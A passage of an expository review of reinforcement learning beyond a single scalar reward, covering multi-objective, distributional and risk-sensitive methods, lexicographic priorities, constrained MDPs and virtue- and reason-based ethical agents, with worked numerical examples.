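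*Scalar reward is not enough* concedes that a scalar reward is enough for an agent to acquire knowledge and to imitate, and that evolution, which optimises only reproductive fitness, produced animals with many separate drives. An artificial agent might likewise develop internal objectives from a single external reward. The reply argues that building these objectives in is more practical than waiting for them to emerge. This is a claim about engineering, so it is compatible with much of what Silver and colleagues say about intelligence.

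A designer who already knows the final utility function doesn't need vectors if that function is a weighted sum. If it is a non-linear function of each run's totals, a scalar reward still suffices, because the designer can again reward the agent with the change in utility at each step. For example, if utility is the product of two totals, an agent that goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) receives 1, and one that goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1) receives 0. But the agent must then keep the accumulated vector in its state. Hayes and colleagues warn that converting a problem to a single objective in advance can make it intractable even when the user's preferences are known.

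If the utility applies to the expected return, no scalar Markov reward can represent it. Skalse and Abate's coin-tossing example showed why: a single reward can never rate a mixture above both of its parts. The designer needs to know the average return on each objective separately, which an ordinary value function for each objective can provide. Strict priorities, under which no amount of one objective can make up for a loss on another, are also hard to capture in any single number.

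Some practical evidence suggests that designers who think they know the right scalar reward may be wrong. Hayes and colleagues describe two studies of a wet clutch, a device that has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward that implicitly covered both aims and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found better policies. One device proves little about others, but an engineer who had stopped after the first study would have missed those policies.

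An agent that keeps its objectives separate must still choose between them. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single reward can hide moral trade-offs. They also point out that moral objectives usually have no common scale, so choosing one policy from the Pareto front is "fundamentally underdetermined". They leave open whether an agent's ethical guidance must eventually be reduced to one scalar.

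Many researchers who start with vectors end with a weighted sum. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) give each human value, such as benevolence or achievement, its own component of the reward. They learn these components from people's comparisons of different courses of action, and describe each group of like-minded people by a set of weights. The separate components show what each group cares about, but the weights limit the preferences it can have. If the two values are benevolence and achievement, no group in this model can prefer a course of action that scores (0.4, 0.4) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Someone who thinks that neither value is worth much without the other would have that preference.

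## Risk and the whole distribution of returns

Even with a single objective, the value function doesn't show how much returns vary around their average. A pension that pays 5 every year has the same expected return as one that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, but most pensioners would prefer the first. A concave utility function can represent this preference because each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before.

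Suppose an agent values its total return at the square root of that return. In its last state it can take a sure 4 or flip a fair coin for 0 or 10. If it has accumulated nothing, the sure 4 is worth 2 and the coin flip is worth half of √10, about 1.58. If it has already accumulated 100, taking the sure 4 gives √104, about 10.20, while the coin flip gives the average of √100 and √110, about 10.24. The agent should therefore take the sure 4 in the first case and flip the coin in the second, although the state and options are the same. It should switch to the coin flip once its accumulated reward exceeds 2.25. An agent that maximises expected return always flips the coin, because the flip has an expected reward of 5.

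### Learning the whole distribution

An agent could predict every possible return and its probability instead of only the average. Researchers had used such distributions for special purposes since the 1970s. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that they should be central to the field. If $Z(s,a)$ is the random return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, then

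$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S',A')$$

where the $D$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. For example, an action may pay 1 and lead with equal probability to a state that returns 0 or a state that returns 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 1 or 10. Taking expectations on both sides gives back the ordinary Bellman equation and a value of 5.5.

For a fixed policy, this equation behaves much like the ordinary Bellman equation. Bellemare and colleagues prove that applying it repeatedly drives any initial guess towards the true distribution. They measure the error by how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn the guess into the true distribution.

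The search for the best policy is less stable. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, so an agent that maximises the mean may choose either. If it breaks ties based on its latest prediction, the predicted distribution can alternate forever between the two reward distributions, while the predicted mean stays at 0.

Bellemare and colleagues built their learning algorithm, C51, on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by a form of Q-learning. It works as follows:

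1. For every action, the network outputs a probability for each of 51 fixed returns, which run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4.
2. The agent computes the mean of each distribution and takes the action with the highest mean, apart from occasional random moves.
3. After each transition, the algorithm finds the action with the highest mean in the next state and takes the distribution for that action.
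4. It multiplies the 51 returns by the discount factor and adds the reward. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a return of 2.4 becomes 3.16.
5. Since 3.16 is not one of the 51 returns, the algorithm divides its probability between the two nearest, giving 90% to 3.2 and 10% to 2.8. This keeps the mean at 3.16. Returns beyond −10 or 10 count as the nearest end point.
6. Training moves the network's probabilities for the original state and action towards the resulting distribution.

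C51's main test was 57 Atari 2600 games, with scores given as a percentage of a human baseline. It had a mean score of 701% and a median of 178%, compared with 228% and 79% for DQN, and it beat DQN on 50 games. The paper originally gave a mean of 1,010%, because episodes of one game, Atlantis, had run past the usual limit of 30 minutes. Even the corrected Atlantis score of 5,199% adds about 91 points to the mean, so the median is a better guide. C51's median was only slightly higher than the 172% of its closest comparable rival, which combined two other improvements to DQN that C51 did not use.

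C51 chooses actions by their mean returns, so a different attitude to risk doesn't explain these results. The agent had the same goal as DQN and was better at learning to achieve it. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that distributions help when the network can only approximate the true returns. In Space Invaders, for example, C51's predictions kept losing the game separate from surviving, whereas an ordinary value would average the two into a return that never occurs.

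Later work improved on C51 faster than it explained why C51 worked. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) pointed to a clear gap between C51 and the theory behind it. The paper's method fixes the probabilities and learns the corresponding returns. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the experimental evidence still came mostly from deep networks, and it was unclear whether simpler tasks would benefit. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) concluded that an easier training objective could not fully explain C51's success.

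Distributional reinforcement learning has nonetheless spread. According to Marthe and colleagues, its practical results include AlphaTensor, which discovered faster ways to multiply matrices, and a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Neuroscientists have also proposed that dopamine neurons encode distributions of returns.

### What the recursion can optimise

An agent that knows the whole distribution of future returns can compute its variance, its median or any other summary. But the theorem by Marthe and colleagues described earlier shows that, for almost every summary, the agent cannot use a recursion on the original state to find the policy for which that summary is best.

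The difficulty arises because dynamic programming works backwards. In each state it keeps one action and discards the rest, without information about what happened earlier or what might have happened elsewhere. In the square-root example, even the exact distributions of both options are not enough to determine which one to keep.

A criterion must therefore satisfy independence, the axiom described earlier, and translation, which means that adding the same amount to every return must not reverse a preference. The median violates independence, which is why the agent that used the median abandoned its plan. The square root violates translation, because adding 100 to every return changes the agent's choice.

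Independence and continuity together leave only expected utilities, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Translation then rules out nearly all of those. The theorem's "generalised means" are therefore a narrower class than the name suggests: the only continuous criteria left are the ordinary mean and the exponential family

$$U_\lambda(G) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda G}\big]$$

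and criteria that rank policies in the same way as one of these. A negative $\lambda$ makes the agent cautious and a positive one makes it seek risk. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the mean, and as it goes to minus infinity, the formula approaches the worst possible return.

The exponential function is special because it turns addition into multiplication. If the agent has already accumulated $c$, then $e^{\lambda(c+G)} = e^{\lambda c}e^{\lambda G}$, so the past multiplies every option by the same positive number. After the logarithm, this becomes

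$$U_\lambda(c+G) = c + U_\lambda(G)$$

With $\lambda = -0.1$, the coin flip between 0 and 10 is worth 3.80, so the agent takes the sure 4. With 100 already in hand, it compares 103.80 with 104 and makes the same choice. A less risk-averse agent with $\lambda = -0.05$ values the coin flip at 4.38, so it flips regardless of how much it already has. For small $\lambda$, the formula is close to the mean plus $\lambda/2$ times the variance. With $\lambda = -0.1$, this approximation gives $5 - 0.05 \times 25 = 3.75$.

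Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, had already used this criterion, solving tasks of limited length by value iteration and endless ones by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. When rewards are not random, the recursion for step $h$ of a task of limited length is

$$Q_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, e^{\lambda \max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s',a')}$$

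This is the ordinary optimality equation with the exponential formula in place of the average over next states. A version of Q-learning also exists for it.

Two other theoretical results single out the same family. Rosas and colleagues report that, when rewards are summed, this family is the only type of utility-based aggregation that satisfies both parts of Condition A. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) cites a 2009 theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer about convex risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes. Among these, only the exponential one gives the same answer when applied in stages as when applied all at once.

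Exponential utility is convenient, but it makes an agent exactly as cautious about a given gamble when it is rich as when it is poor. Such an agent therefore cannot behave like the square-root agent, which accepts a gamble when rich that it would refuse when poor, even though that behaviour is common and seems reasonable.

Discounting can make the agent's best choice depend on when it is made. Suppose the agent with $\lambda = -0.1$ applies the formula to its total discounted return, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the choice between the sure 4 and the coin flip comes immediately or after one step, the agent should take the 4. If it comes after two steps, discounting has shrunk the stakes to 81%, and the agent should flip the coin. Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, found that the best policies for exponential utility over an infinite horizon may have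 to change with time. A designer can instead apply the exponential formula at each step and discount the result. This removes the dependence on time, but the agent then no longer maximises the exponential utility of its total discounted return.

Evaluating a fixed policy is again much easier than finding the best one. The agent can compute the variance recursively by tracking the mean and the mean square of the return together. For quantiles and most other criteria, it can approximate the whole distribution and calculate the criterion from that. Marthe and colleagues tested this approximation on a chain of 70 random rewards of 0 or 1, representing each distribution by 1,000 points. Returns could be as high as 70, and their theory limits the error in the distribution to 2.45. The actual error was about half that limit.

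### Conditional value at risk

Engineers and banks often care most about the bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return in the worst fraction $\tau$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(G) = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here $F^{-1}(u)$ is the return that a fraction $u$ of outcomes do not exceed. CVaR is the mean at $\tau = 1$ and approaches the worst case as $\tau$ approaches 0. For the coin flip between 0 and 10, it is 0 at $\tau = 0.1$ and 3.75 at $\tau = 0.8$. Unlike the $\tau$-quantile alone, CVaR reflects how bad the returns below that quantile are.

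An agent that plans with CVaR can abandon its plan partway through. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with two states, A and B, in which the agent judges every option by its average return over the worst tenth of outcomes. From A, the agent can accept a certain loss of 4 or take an action that returns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to B. At B, it can take 0 or a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

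| Plan for B | CVaR seen from A | CVaR seen from B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the gamble | 0.7 | −2 |
| Take 0 | 0 | 0 |

At A, the worst tenth of outcomes are those in which the agent reaches B, so it averages over everything that could happen there and prefers the gamble. Once at B, it considers only the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes, which is the loss of 2, and prefers 0. The preference reverses because CVaR violates the independence axiom.

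Gagne and Dayan compare three ways to handle this. A "fixed" agent applies the same $\tau$ again in each state and abandons its plan. Some distributional agents work this way. Marthe and colleagues point out that such agents are not guaranteed to find the best policy for their criterion, though in some experiments they have learned faster or earned a higher average return, perhaps because they explore differently.

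A "precommitted" agent keeps judging outcomes from the starting state. In the example, it changes $\tau$ from 0.1 at A to 1 at B and takes the gamble as planned. A "nested" agent applies CVaR to the CVaR of the next state, at every step. It never departs from its own plan, but it becomes more cautious with each added step. Gagne and Dayan add a one in 10,000 chance, measured from A, of losing 5. At each stage this loss falls in the worst tenth of what comes next, so the nested agent treats it as certain and accepts the sure loss of 4 instead.

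Which agent is right depends on whether the starting point has a special status. A company that sends out thousands of delivery robots and judges each trip as a whole should want precommitment. Precommitment is harder to justify for a person halfway through life, who may see no reason to take a gamble now because it looked good years ago.

A designer can find the precommitted policy by searching over thresholds, as with the median. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, build on a solution that Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011. It introduces a target $b$ and rewrites the problem as

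$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(G) = \max_b \Big[\, b - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - G,\, 0)\big]\Big]$$

The inner problem is to minimise the average shortfall below the target. This objective is an expected utility, so it has a recursion once the state records the reward accumulated so far. In the example, any target from 1 to 2 gives the best result, 0.7. With a target of 1, an agent at B expects a shortfall of 0.3 from the gamble and 1 from taking 0, so it gambles, as planned. Ávila Pires and colleagues try a grid of targets, but the designer has to work out the grid's range for each problem.

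A rival method adds the current risk level to the state instead of the accumulated reward. This level can change over time, much as the precommitted agent's moved from 0.1 to 1. The method evaluates a given policy correctly, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that it can miss the best policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) finds that a better algorithm cannot fully solve the problem, because in some MDPs no single policy that depends on the risk level is best for every initial risk level.

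### Adding the accumulated reward

The square-root agent needs the same extra memory. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2014) shows that problems with general utilities become ordinary MDPs on an extended state. Without discounting, the agent's reward can again be the increase in utility. If the agent has already accumulated 100, the sure 4 gives a reward of 0.198 and the coin flip gives 0.244 on average. An ordinary value function on this larger state gives the right answer, so the agent does not need to learn a distribution.

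Risk seems to extend the Bellman value function rather than replace it. Distributional learning applies the same recursion to the whole distribution of returns. Risk-sensitive goals mostly require adding information to the state, after which an expected value is enough. CVaR fits least well, because the value function solves only the inner optimization problem and the goal itself is not an expected return under any reward.

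Ávila Pires and colleagues combine both extensions and study which criteria the combination can optimise. With discounting, their guarantee requires that multiplying all returns by $\gamma$ never reverse a preference. In endless tasks, the criterion must also not be infinitely sensitive to small changes in return. The square root meets the first requirement but is infinitely steep at zero, so the guarantee covers it only in tasks of limited length. Exponential utility fails the first requirement because its preferences can reverse when the stakes shrink, as in the earlier example.

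For tasks of limited length without discounting, distributional dynamic programming can also optimise a criterion that no reward can reproduce, even with the larger state. The criterion gives a policy 1 if a negative return is impossible and 0 otherwise. This adds little in practice, because an agent rewarded with 1 for finishing without a loss will also find a completely safe policy whenever one exists. The agent differs only in preferring a 1% chance of loss to a 50% chance, which most designers would want, while the criterion scores both 0. It is still unknown whether distributional dynamic programming can optimise anything beyond expected utilities in endless discounted tasks.

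The larger state also has uses that have little to do with caution. Ávila Pires and colleagues let the designer choose the initial value of the accumulated reward, which they call the stock. If each apple adds 1 and the goal is to finish with a stock as close to 0 as possible, an agent collects three apples when it starts at −3 and two when it starts at −2. They built this into a deep learning agent, DηN, and tested it in small grid worlds and the Atari game Pong. In Pong, one trained agent could reach various scores on request. C51 had no such record of the past, and in Pong it could keep predicting a reward it had already received.

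They also propose an optimistic CVaR, the average of the best fraction of outcomes. It suits searches such as AlphaTensor's, where one exceptional result is very valuable and researchers can discard the failures.

A better risk criterion improves safety only if the returns themselves are sensible. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Knox and others of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even under the most risk-averse of these, a driving policy would be acceptable with 2,000 times the study's estimated crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. CVaR would give the crashes more weight, but the penalty for each crash would still come from the same reward function.

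## Values that may not be traded off

If crashes are penalized in the reward, other rewards can offset them. A self-driving car that loses 1,000 points for a crash and gains 1 for every minute saved should accept an extra crash risk of one in 2,000 to save a minute. Many people think that some duties and prohibitions must not be broken, no matter how much time it would save.

Designers often turn duties into penalties and bonuses anyway. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, simulated a robot that fetches milk across a 10-by-10 grid with 16 babies on it, five of them crying. The original reward was 20 for the milk and −1 per step. Their method adds a penalty when the robot is more likely than people to take an action they rarely take, and a bonus for taking actions that people strongly prefer and it has neglected. The robot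 learned to comfort more of the crying babies and to walk over fewer of the others. The human data came from simulated people who followed these rules 95% of the time, so it clearly reflected the duties. But because each duty was a term in the reward, the robot could still trade it off. If the penalty for walking over a baby came to 3, the robot would do it to avoid a detour of four steps.

### Lexicographic order

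A lexicographic order ranks options the way a dictionary ranks words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. An agent that puts safety strictly first compares two policies by safety, and looks at performance only if they tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives an example in which such an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but goes for the reward from a state where both routes are equally safe.

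Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent an order that puts safety first and uses performance only to break ties, if both vary over a continuum. Let safety $x$ and performance $y$ each take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose that a function $f$ gives every pair a number in the right order. For each $x$, $f(x,1)$ is larger than $f(x,0)$, so some fraction lies between them. The intervals for different values of $x$ cannot overlap, because every pair with more safety ranks above every pair with less, so each $x$ would have a different fraction. This is impossible, because all the fractions can be put in a list but the numbers from 0 to 1 cannot. The problem can arise even in a small MDP, because policies that choose actions at random can produce a continuum of safety levels.

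Strict priority violates only one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, continuity. Suppose a good outcome is better than a mediocre one, and a fatal accident is infinitely worse than both. Continuity requires some mixture of the good outcome and the accident to be exactly as good as the mediocre outcome. No such mixture exists, because a mixture with any chance of an accident is worse than the mediocre outcome, and one with no chance is better.

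Shakerinava and colleagues build on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences satisfy the other three axioms, an agent can still maximise expected utility, but the utility is a vector and the comparison is lexicographic. Shakerinava and colleagues add the assumption that past events do not change the ranking of possible futures, except for events after which nothing matters any more. They then prove that the utility of an event $e$ followed by a sequence $\tau$ is

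$$\mathbf{u}(e\cdot\tau) = \mathbf{r}(e) + \Gamma(e)\,\mathbf{u}(\tau)$$

Strict priorities rule out a scalar reward, but this is still Bellman's recursion, with a vector of rewards and a matrix $\Gamma(e)$ in place of the discount factor. The matrix can add a multiple of later safety to performance, because performance is compared only between equally safe futures, which receive the same addition. It cannot add performance to safety. Under a stronger axiom about time, the matrix becomes the usual constant $\gamma$.

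### A large enough penalty

Defenders of scalar rewards have a strong reply, which is that a large enough penalty for harm reproduces the strict priority in any MDP with finitely many states and actions. Such an MDP has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Let $D$ be the largest difference in performance between any two of them, and $\delta$ the smallest non-zero difference in expected harm. If the penalty per unit of harm is above $D/\delta$, no gain in performance can make up for more harm, so the scalar reward ranks all these policies exactly as the strict priority does. An optimal policy for the scalar reward is then also optimal under the strict priority.

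However, $D$ and $\delta$ depend on the environment. Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 to a delivery robot. If the shortcut adds a 1% risk of collision, the collision penalty has to be above 1,000 to deter the robot. If the added risk is 0.01%, the penalty has to be above 100,000. No finite penalty is large enough for every environment, so the designer has to know something about the environment in advance, as with the robot and the door.

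The weight that moral rewards need can vary considerably even in a toy world. In her master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) simulated a robot that delivers packages across a river and has to rescue people who fall in. She used an existing algorithm to compute how much weight the moral rewards needed for the best policy always to put them first. A weight of 0.53 was enough if the robot always started from the same position, but covering every possible state required 3.56, because in one state the robot was about to deliver its package and had to turn back for a rescue. In other layouts, moving the spot where people fell in raised the necessary weight from 1.95 to 2.2, and moving a person from one bridge to another raised it from 1.95 to 2.49.

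A designer who can set limits on $D$ and $\delta$ can still choose one penalty for all environments within those limits. If performance never varies by more than 10 and the designer ignores risk differences below one in 100,000, a penalty slightly over 1 million is enough. The designer may want to ignore very small risks. A robot that gave strict priority to avoiding collisions would never leave its depot if every trip carried some risk, and people who drive to work evidently accept a small risk to others.

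### Constrained Markov decision processes

Engineers often set a limit on harm instead. A constrained Markov decision process has a reward and a separate cost, each with its own value function, and a budget $d$ for the expected total cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\ V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le d$$

The usual way to solve it is the Lagrangian method, which charges the agent a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost and then looks for the right price:

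$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \Big[\,V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\,\big(V_c^{\pi} - d\big)\Big]$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP with the reward $r - \lambda c$, so the Bellman equation applies. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the agent exceeds its limit on $c$. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how the update lowers $\lambda$ when the agent is below the limit, which lets the agent concentrate on its main reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates $\lambda$ more slowly than it updates the policy, so that the policy has time to adapt to each value of $\lambda$.

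Suppose a delivery robot has an average cost budget of 5 and can take one of two roads on each trip. The careful road has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0, and the fast road has a reward of 10 and a cost of 10. The robot does best by taking each road half the time, which gives an average reward of 7 and uses the whole budget. The table shows the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost for three values of $\lambda$.

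| Policy | Reward | Cost | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful road | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each road half the time | 7 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Fast road | 10 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The fast road is best when the penalty is below 0.6, and the careful road is best when it is higher. At 0.6, all three policies tie, so the robot has no reason to choose the mixture over the fast road, even though the fast road exceeds the budget. A more sophisticated scalar reward cannot help, for the same reason as in Skalse and Abate's coin-tossing example.

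*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "the scalarization fallacy" for the idea that the right weight on the cost would turn the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP. A single reward comes close to the right answer only when the budget is close to the lowest or highest possible cost, where one of the rewards dominates.

The same tie makes training unstable. When the penalty weight is below 0.6, the robot always takes the fast road and exceeds the limit, so the weight rises. Once the weight is above 0.6, the robot always takes the careful road and the weight falls. The average over training approaches the right mixture, but the latest policy may never settle. Moskovitz and colleagues saw this when they trained a simulated figure to walk while keeping its height below a limit. In a single run, the figure switched between walking normally and lying on the ground,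 although the average over several runs looked smooth. To fix this, they double the current gradient and subtract the previous one at each update, for both the policy and the penalty weight. They prove that the latest policy then converges under certain conditions, and report better results than strong existing algorithms on difficult control tasks.

Under a constraint on average cost, the robot that mixes its roads still goes 5 over budget on half of its trips. If half of all trips start somewhere with no possible cost, the robot can take the fast road on all the remaining trips and still have an average cost of 5. The right choice at the same fork therefore depends on where other trips start. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes this dependence on the starting distribution, which an ordinary MDP does not have. Lexicographic priorities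 avoid it, because an agent can keep only the safest actions in each state and then choose the most rewarding of them, wherever it started and without any random choice.

A designer can instead limit how often a single trip goes over budget. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) studies constraints of this wider kind, which apply to the expected utility of the return, and suggests that solving problems with such constraints may require the agent to track its accumulated rewards and costs.

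### Learning with strict priorities

A budget requires the designer to know how much safety is possible. If it is too tight, no policy satisfies it, and if it is too loose, the agent causes avoidable harm. Lexicographic reinforcement learning asks for as much safety as possible instead. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of Q-learning that keeps a separate table of action values for each objective:

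1. In each state, the agent finds the highest value for the first objective and keeps every action within a small tolerance $\tau$ of it.
2. Among those actions, it finds the highest value for the second objective and again keeps the actions within $\tau$, and so on down the list.
3. It chooses at random among the remaining actions, apart from occasional exploration.
4. It updates each table as Q-learning does, except that the maximum for the next state covers only actions that have passed the filters for all higher objectives.

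The tolerance $\tau$ is necessary because learned estimates almost never tie exactly. The proof that the algorithm finds the best policy requires $\tau$ to be smaller than any real difference between the values of two actions, and Skalse and colleagues admit that a designer generally cannot know the smallest such difference in advance. The same unknown quantity made it hard to choose a large enough penalty. But even if $\tau$ is too large, the eventual loss on the first objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 for a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

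They also adapted policy-gradient methods, which improve each objective while Lagrange multipliers prevent the higher ones from getting worse. They compared their algorithms with three constrained ones, running each ten times in three environments:

- In CartSafe, an agent balances a pole on a cart that should stay inside a safe region. The lexicographic value-based agent earned the most reward of the safer agents.
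- In GridNav, an agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares and moves in a random direction 10% of the time. The lexicographic value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward at all. The two lexicographic policy-gradient agents earned the most.
- In Intersection, a car crosses dense traffic. Every algorithm caused about as many collisions as a random driver, although some reached their destination more often.

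Skalse and colleagues describe the result in Intersection as failing gracefully, because the agents still improved on the second objective. This is not reassuring for a car, because an agent that puts safety first but cannot learn to be safe may crash while improving on its second objective. The constrained algorithms had slightly different goals from the lexicographic ones, so the comparison is only approximate. None of the lexicographic algorithms guarantees safety during training.

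A threshold can prevent the paralysis seen in GridNav. In thresholded lexicographic ordering, once an objective reaches a set level, further gains in it don't count and the agent turns to the next objective. A taxi might have to arrive within 30 minutes and save fuel if it can. Whether it should take a slower road to save fuel then depends on how long it has already driven, much as the square-root agent's choice depended on its accumulated reward. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the Bellman optimality equation fails for such orderings. They find that existing adaptations of Q-learning perform very poorly in most cases, sometimes never reaching the goal. They propose a policy-gradient method that avoids learning an optimal value function. They also show how to use constrained MDPs by adding constraints in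 order of importance until no policy can satisfy them all.

### Virtues as lasting habits

Constraints and priorities still require someone to define each kind of harm. Ghasemi and Crowley object that rules written in advance break down in ambiguous or changing situations, and that an agent can comply with them without acquiring any lasting habits. In their December 2025 roadmap, they propose judging an agent by its virtues, such as honesty or fairness, which they treat as tendencies of the policy that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change.

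The most concrete part of the roadmap is affinity-based reinforcement learning, which other researchers had developed. The designer writes down a "virtue prior", a policy $\pi_0$ that gives the probability of each action for a virtuous agent. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta L$$

where $R$ is the task reward, $L$ is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the habit. The prior does not have to solve the task, only to tilt the agent towards certain kinds of action.

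This does not keep the agent honest if a lie earns enough. Suppose the prior is honest with probability 0.9, and a lie earns $g$ more than the truth. The best policy is then honest with probability $0.9 - g/(2\beta)$, or never if that number is negative. With $\beta = 5$, the agent is honest 80% of the time when a lie earns 1 more, half the time when it earns 4 more, and never when it earns 9 more. A designer who wants the agent to stay honest when incentives change has to know how much lies will earn, just as they would if they used a penalty.

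The other components are less specific. Agents could learn virtues, each with its own objective, from the imperfect example of people or other agents. Designers could also draw on other ethical traditions, for instance by rewarding reversible, low-impact actions in the spirit of the Daoist idea of *wu-wei*. To combine these approaches, Ghasemi and Crowley sketch an "orchestrator" in which a guard first blocks actions that break non-negotiable rules, and a learned router then hands control to either a virtue-based policy or one that optimises outcomes. Only the guard protects values that the agent may not trade off, and it uses the kind of fixed rule that Ghasemi and Crowley criticise.

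Ghasemi and Crowley report no experiments of their own. The affinity method was tested in a simplified game modelled on *Papers, Please*, in which the player works as a border inspector. The agent acted virtuously more often as the habit strength increased. Ghasemi and Crowley note that this game had only one learning agent and that the results were sensitive to the choice of prior and strength. They suggest testing whether an agent keeps its virtues when its partners change or its incentives reverse, but the orchestrator and these tests remain proposals.

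### Reasons with priorities

Dargasz built and tested a more complete alternative, published in July 2025. Her agent represents morality as a set of rules that derive obligations from facts, and ranks the rules in case they conflict. If a person is in the water, one rule gives the agent a duty to rescue them. If a person is on the bridge, another gives it a duty not to push anyone off. The approach follows the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons, in which a rule holds unless a higher-ranking rule defeats it.

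The agent works as follows:

1. It receives a list of the morally relevant facts in the current state.
2. It finds the rules that apply and checks whether it can fulfil all their obligations. If it cannot, the higher-ranking rule wins, and if neither ranks higher, it picks one at random.
3. If a duty to rescue applies, a neural network trained for rescues takes control. If only the prohibition applies, the delivery network stays in control, but a shield blocks any action that another network considers too likely to push someone.
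4. A "moral judge" watches. If the agent neglects an obligation, the judge names the obligation and the fact behind it. The agent adds the rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules it had been following.

The rules determine which goal the agent pursues, but the delivery and rescue networks learn by deep Q-learning, so the agent still uses value functions to work out how to reach that goal.

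In the main test, one person crosses the bridge while another may fall into the water. The judge had taught the agent that rescuing people takes priority over not pushing people. Dargasz compared this agent with one that maximised a weighted sum of the rewards for deliveries, rescues and not pushing people.

| Result over 1,000 episodes | Reason-based agent | Weighted-sum agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
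| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Successful rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent detected a conflict 44 times and pushed someone each time, as its ranking required. The weighted-sum agent learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It also learned where people fell in and went there to wait for them. On these figures, the weighted-sum agent behaved better because only it took consequences into account.

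Dargasz argues that the ranking is reasonable for a judge who does not know how long a person can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push someone in. She then made both random and started every episode in a conflict. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step and a 50% chance that a collision would push someone in, the agent pushed in 456 people and completed 761 rescues in 1,000 episodes. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it still rushed across the bridge, pushing in 450 people and completing only 413 rescues. Dargasz sees an advantage in this steadiness, since a weighted-sum agent might abruptly change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%. But she acknowledges that ignoring consequences is a serious limitation.

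Her stronger evidence concerns changes to the environment. When she moved the spot where people fell in, both agents failed at most rescues. The reason-based agent needed only a new rescue network, while the weighted-sum agent needed a new weight and complete retraining. On a larger grid, the reason-based agent could still learn the task, but the algorithm for computing the other agent's weight had not finished after two hours. This slowness is a weakness of that one algorithm, and a designer could have found a workable weight by trial and error.

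The parts of the agent are not fully independent, however. In one layout, a person permanently blocked the shorter of two bridges. A delivery network trained without the shield had learned the value of the route over that bridge, which the shield never allowed it to take. It kept trying to cross there and delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. After training with the shield, it took the other bridge and delivered every package.

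Both agents also showed how demanding a strict priority can be. In another layout, a person in the water could not get out but was in no danger of drowning. The agent could have delivered its package on the way to the rescue by taking a slightly longer route. Both agents took the shortest route to the person, although most people would probably have allowed the detour.

The judge in these experiments was a program with fixed rules and a fixed ranking. Dargasz suggests that a group of stakeholders could replace it, but they would first have to agree on which reasons take priority.

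## Combining the values of many people

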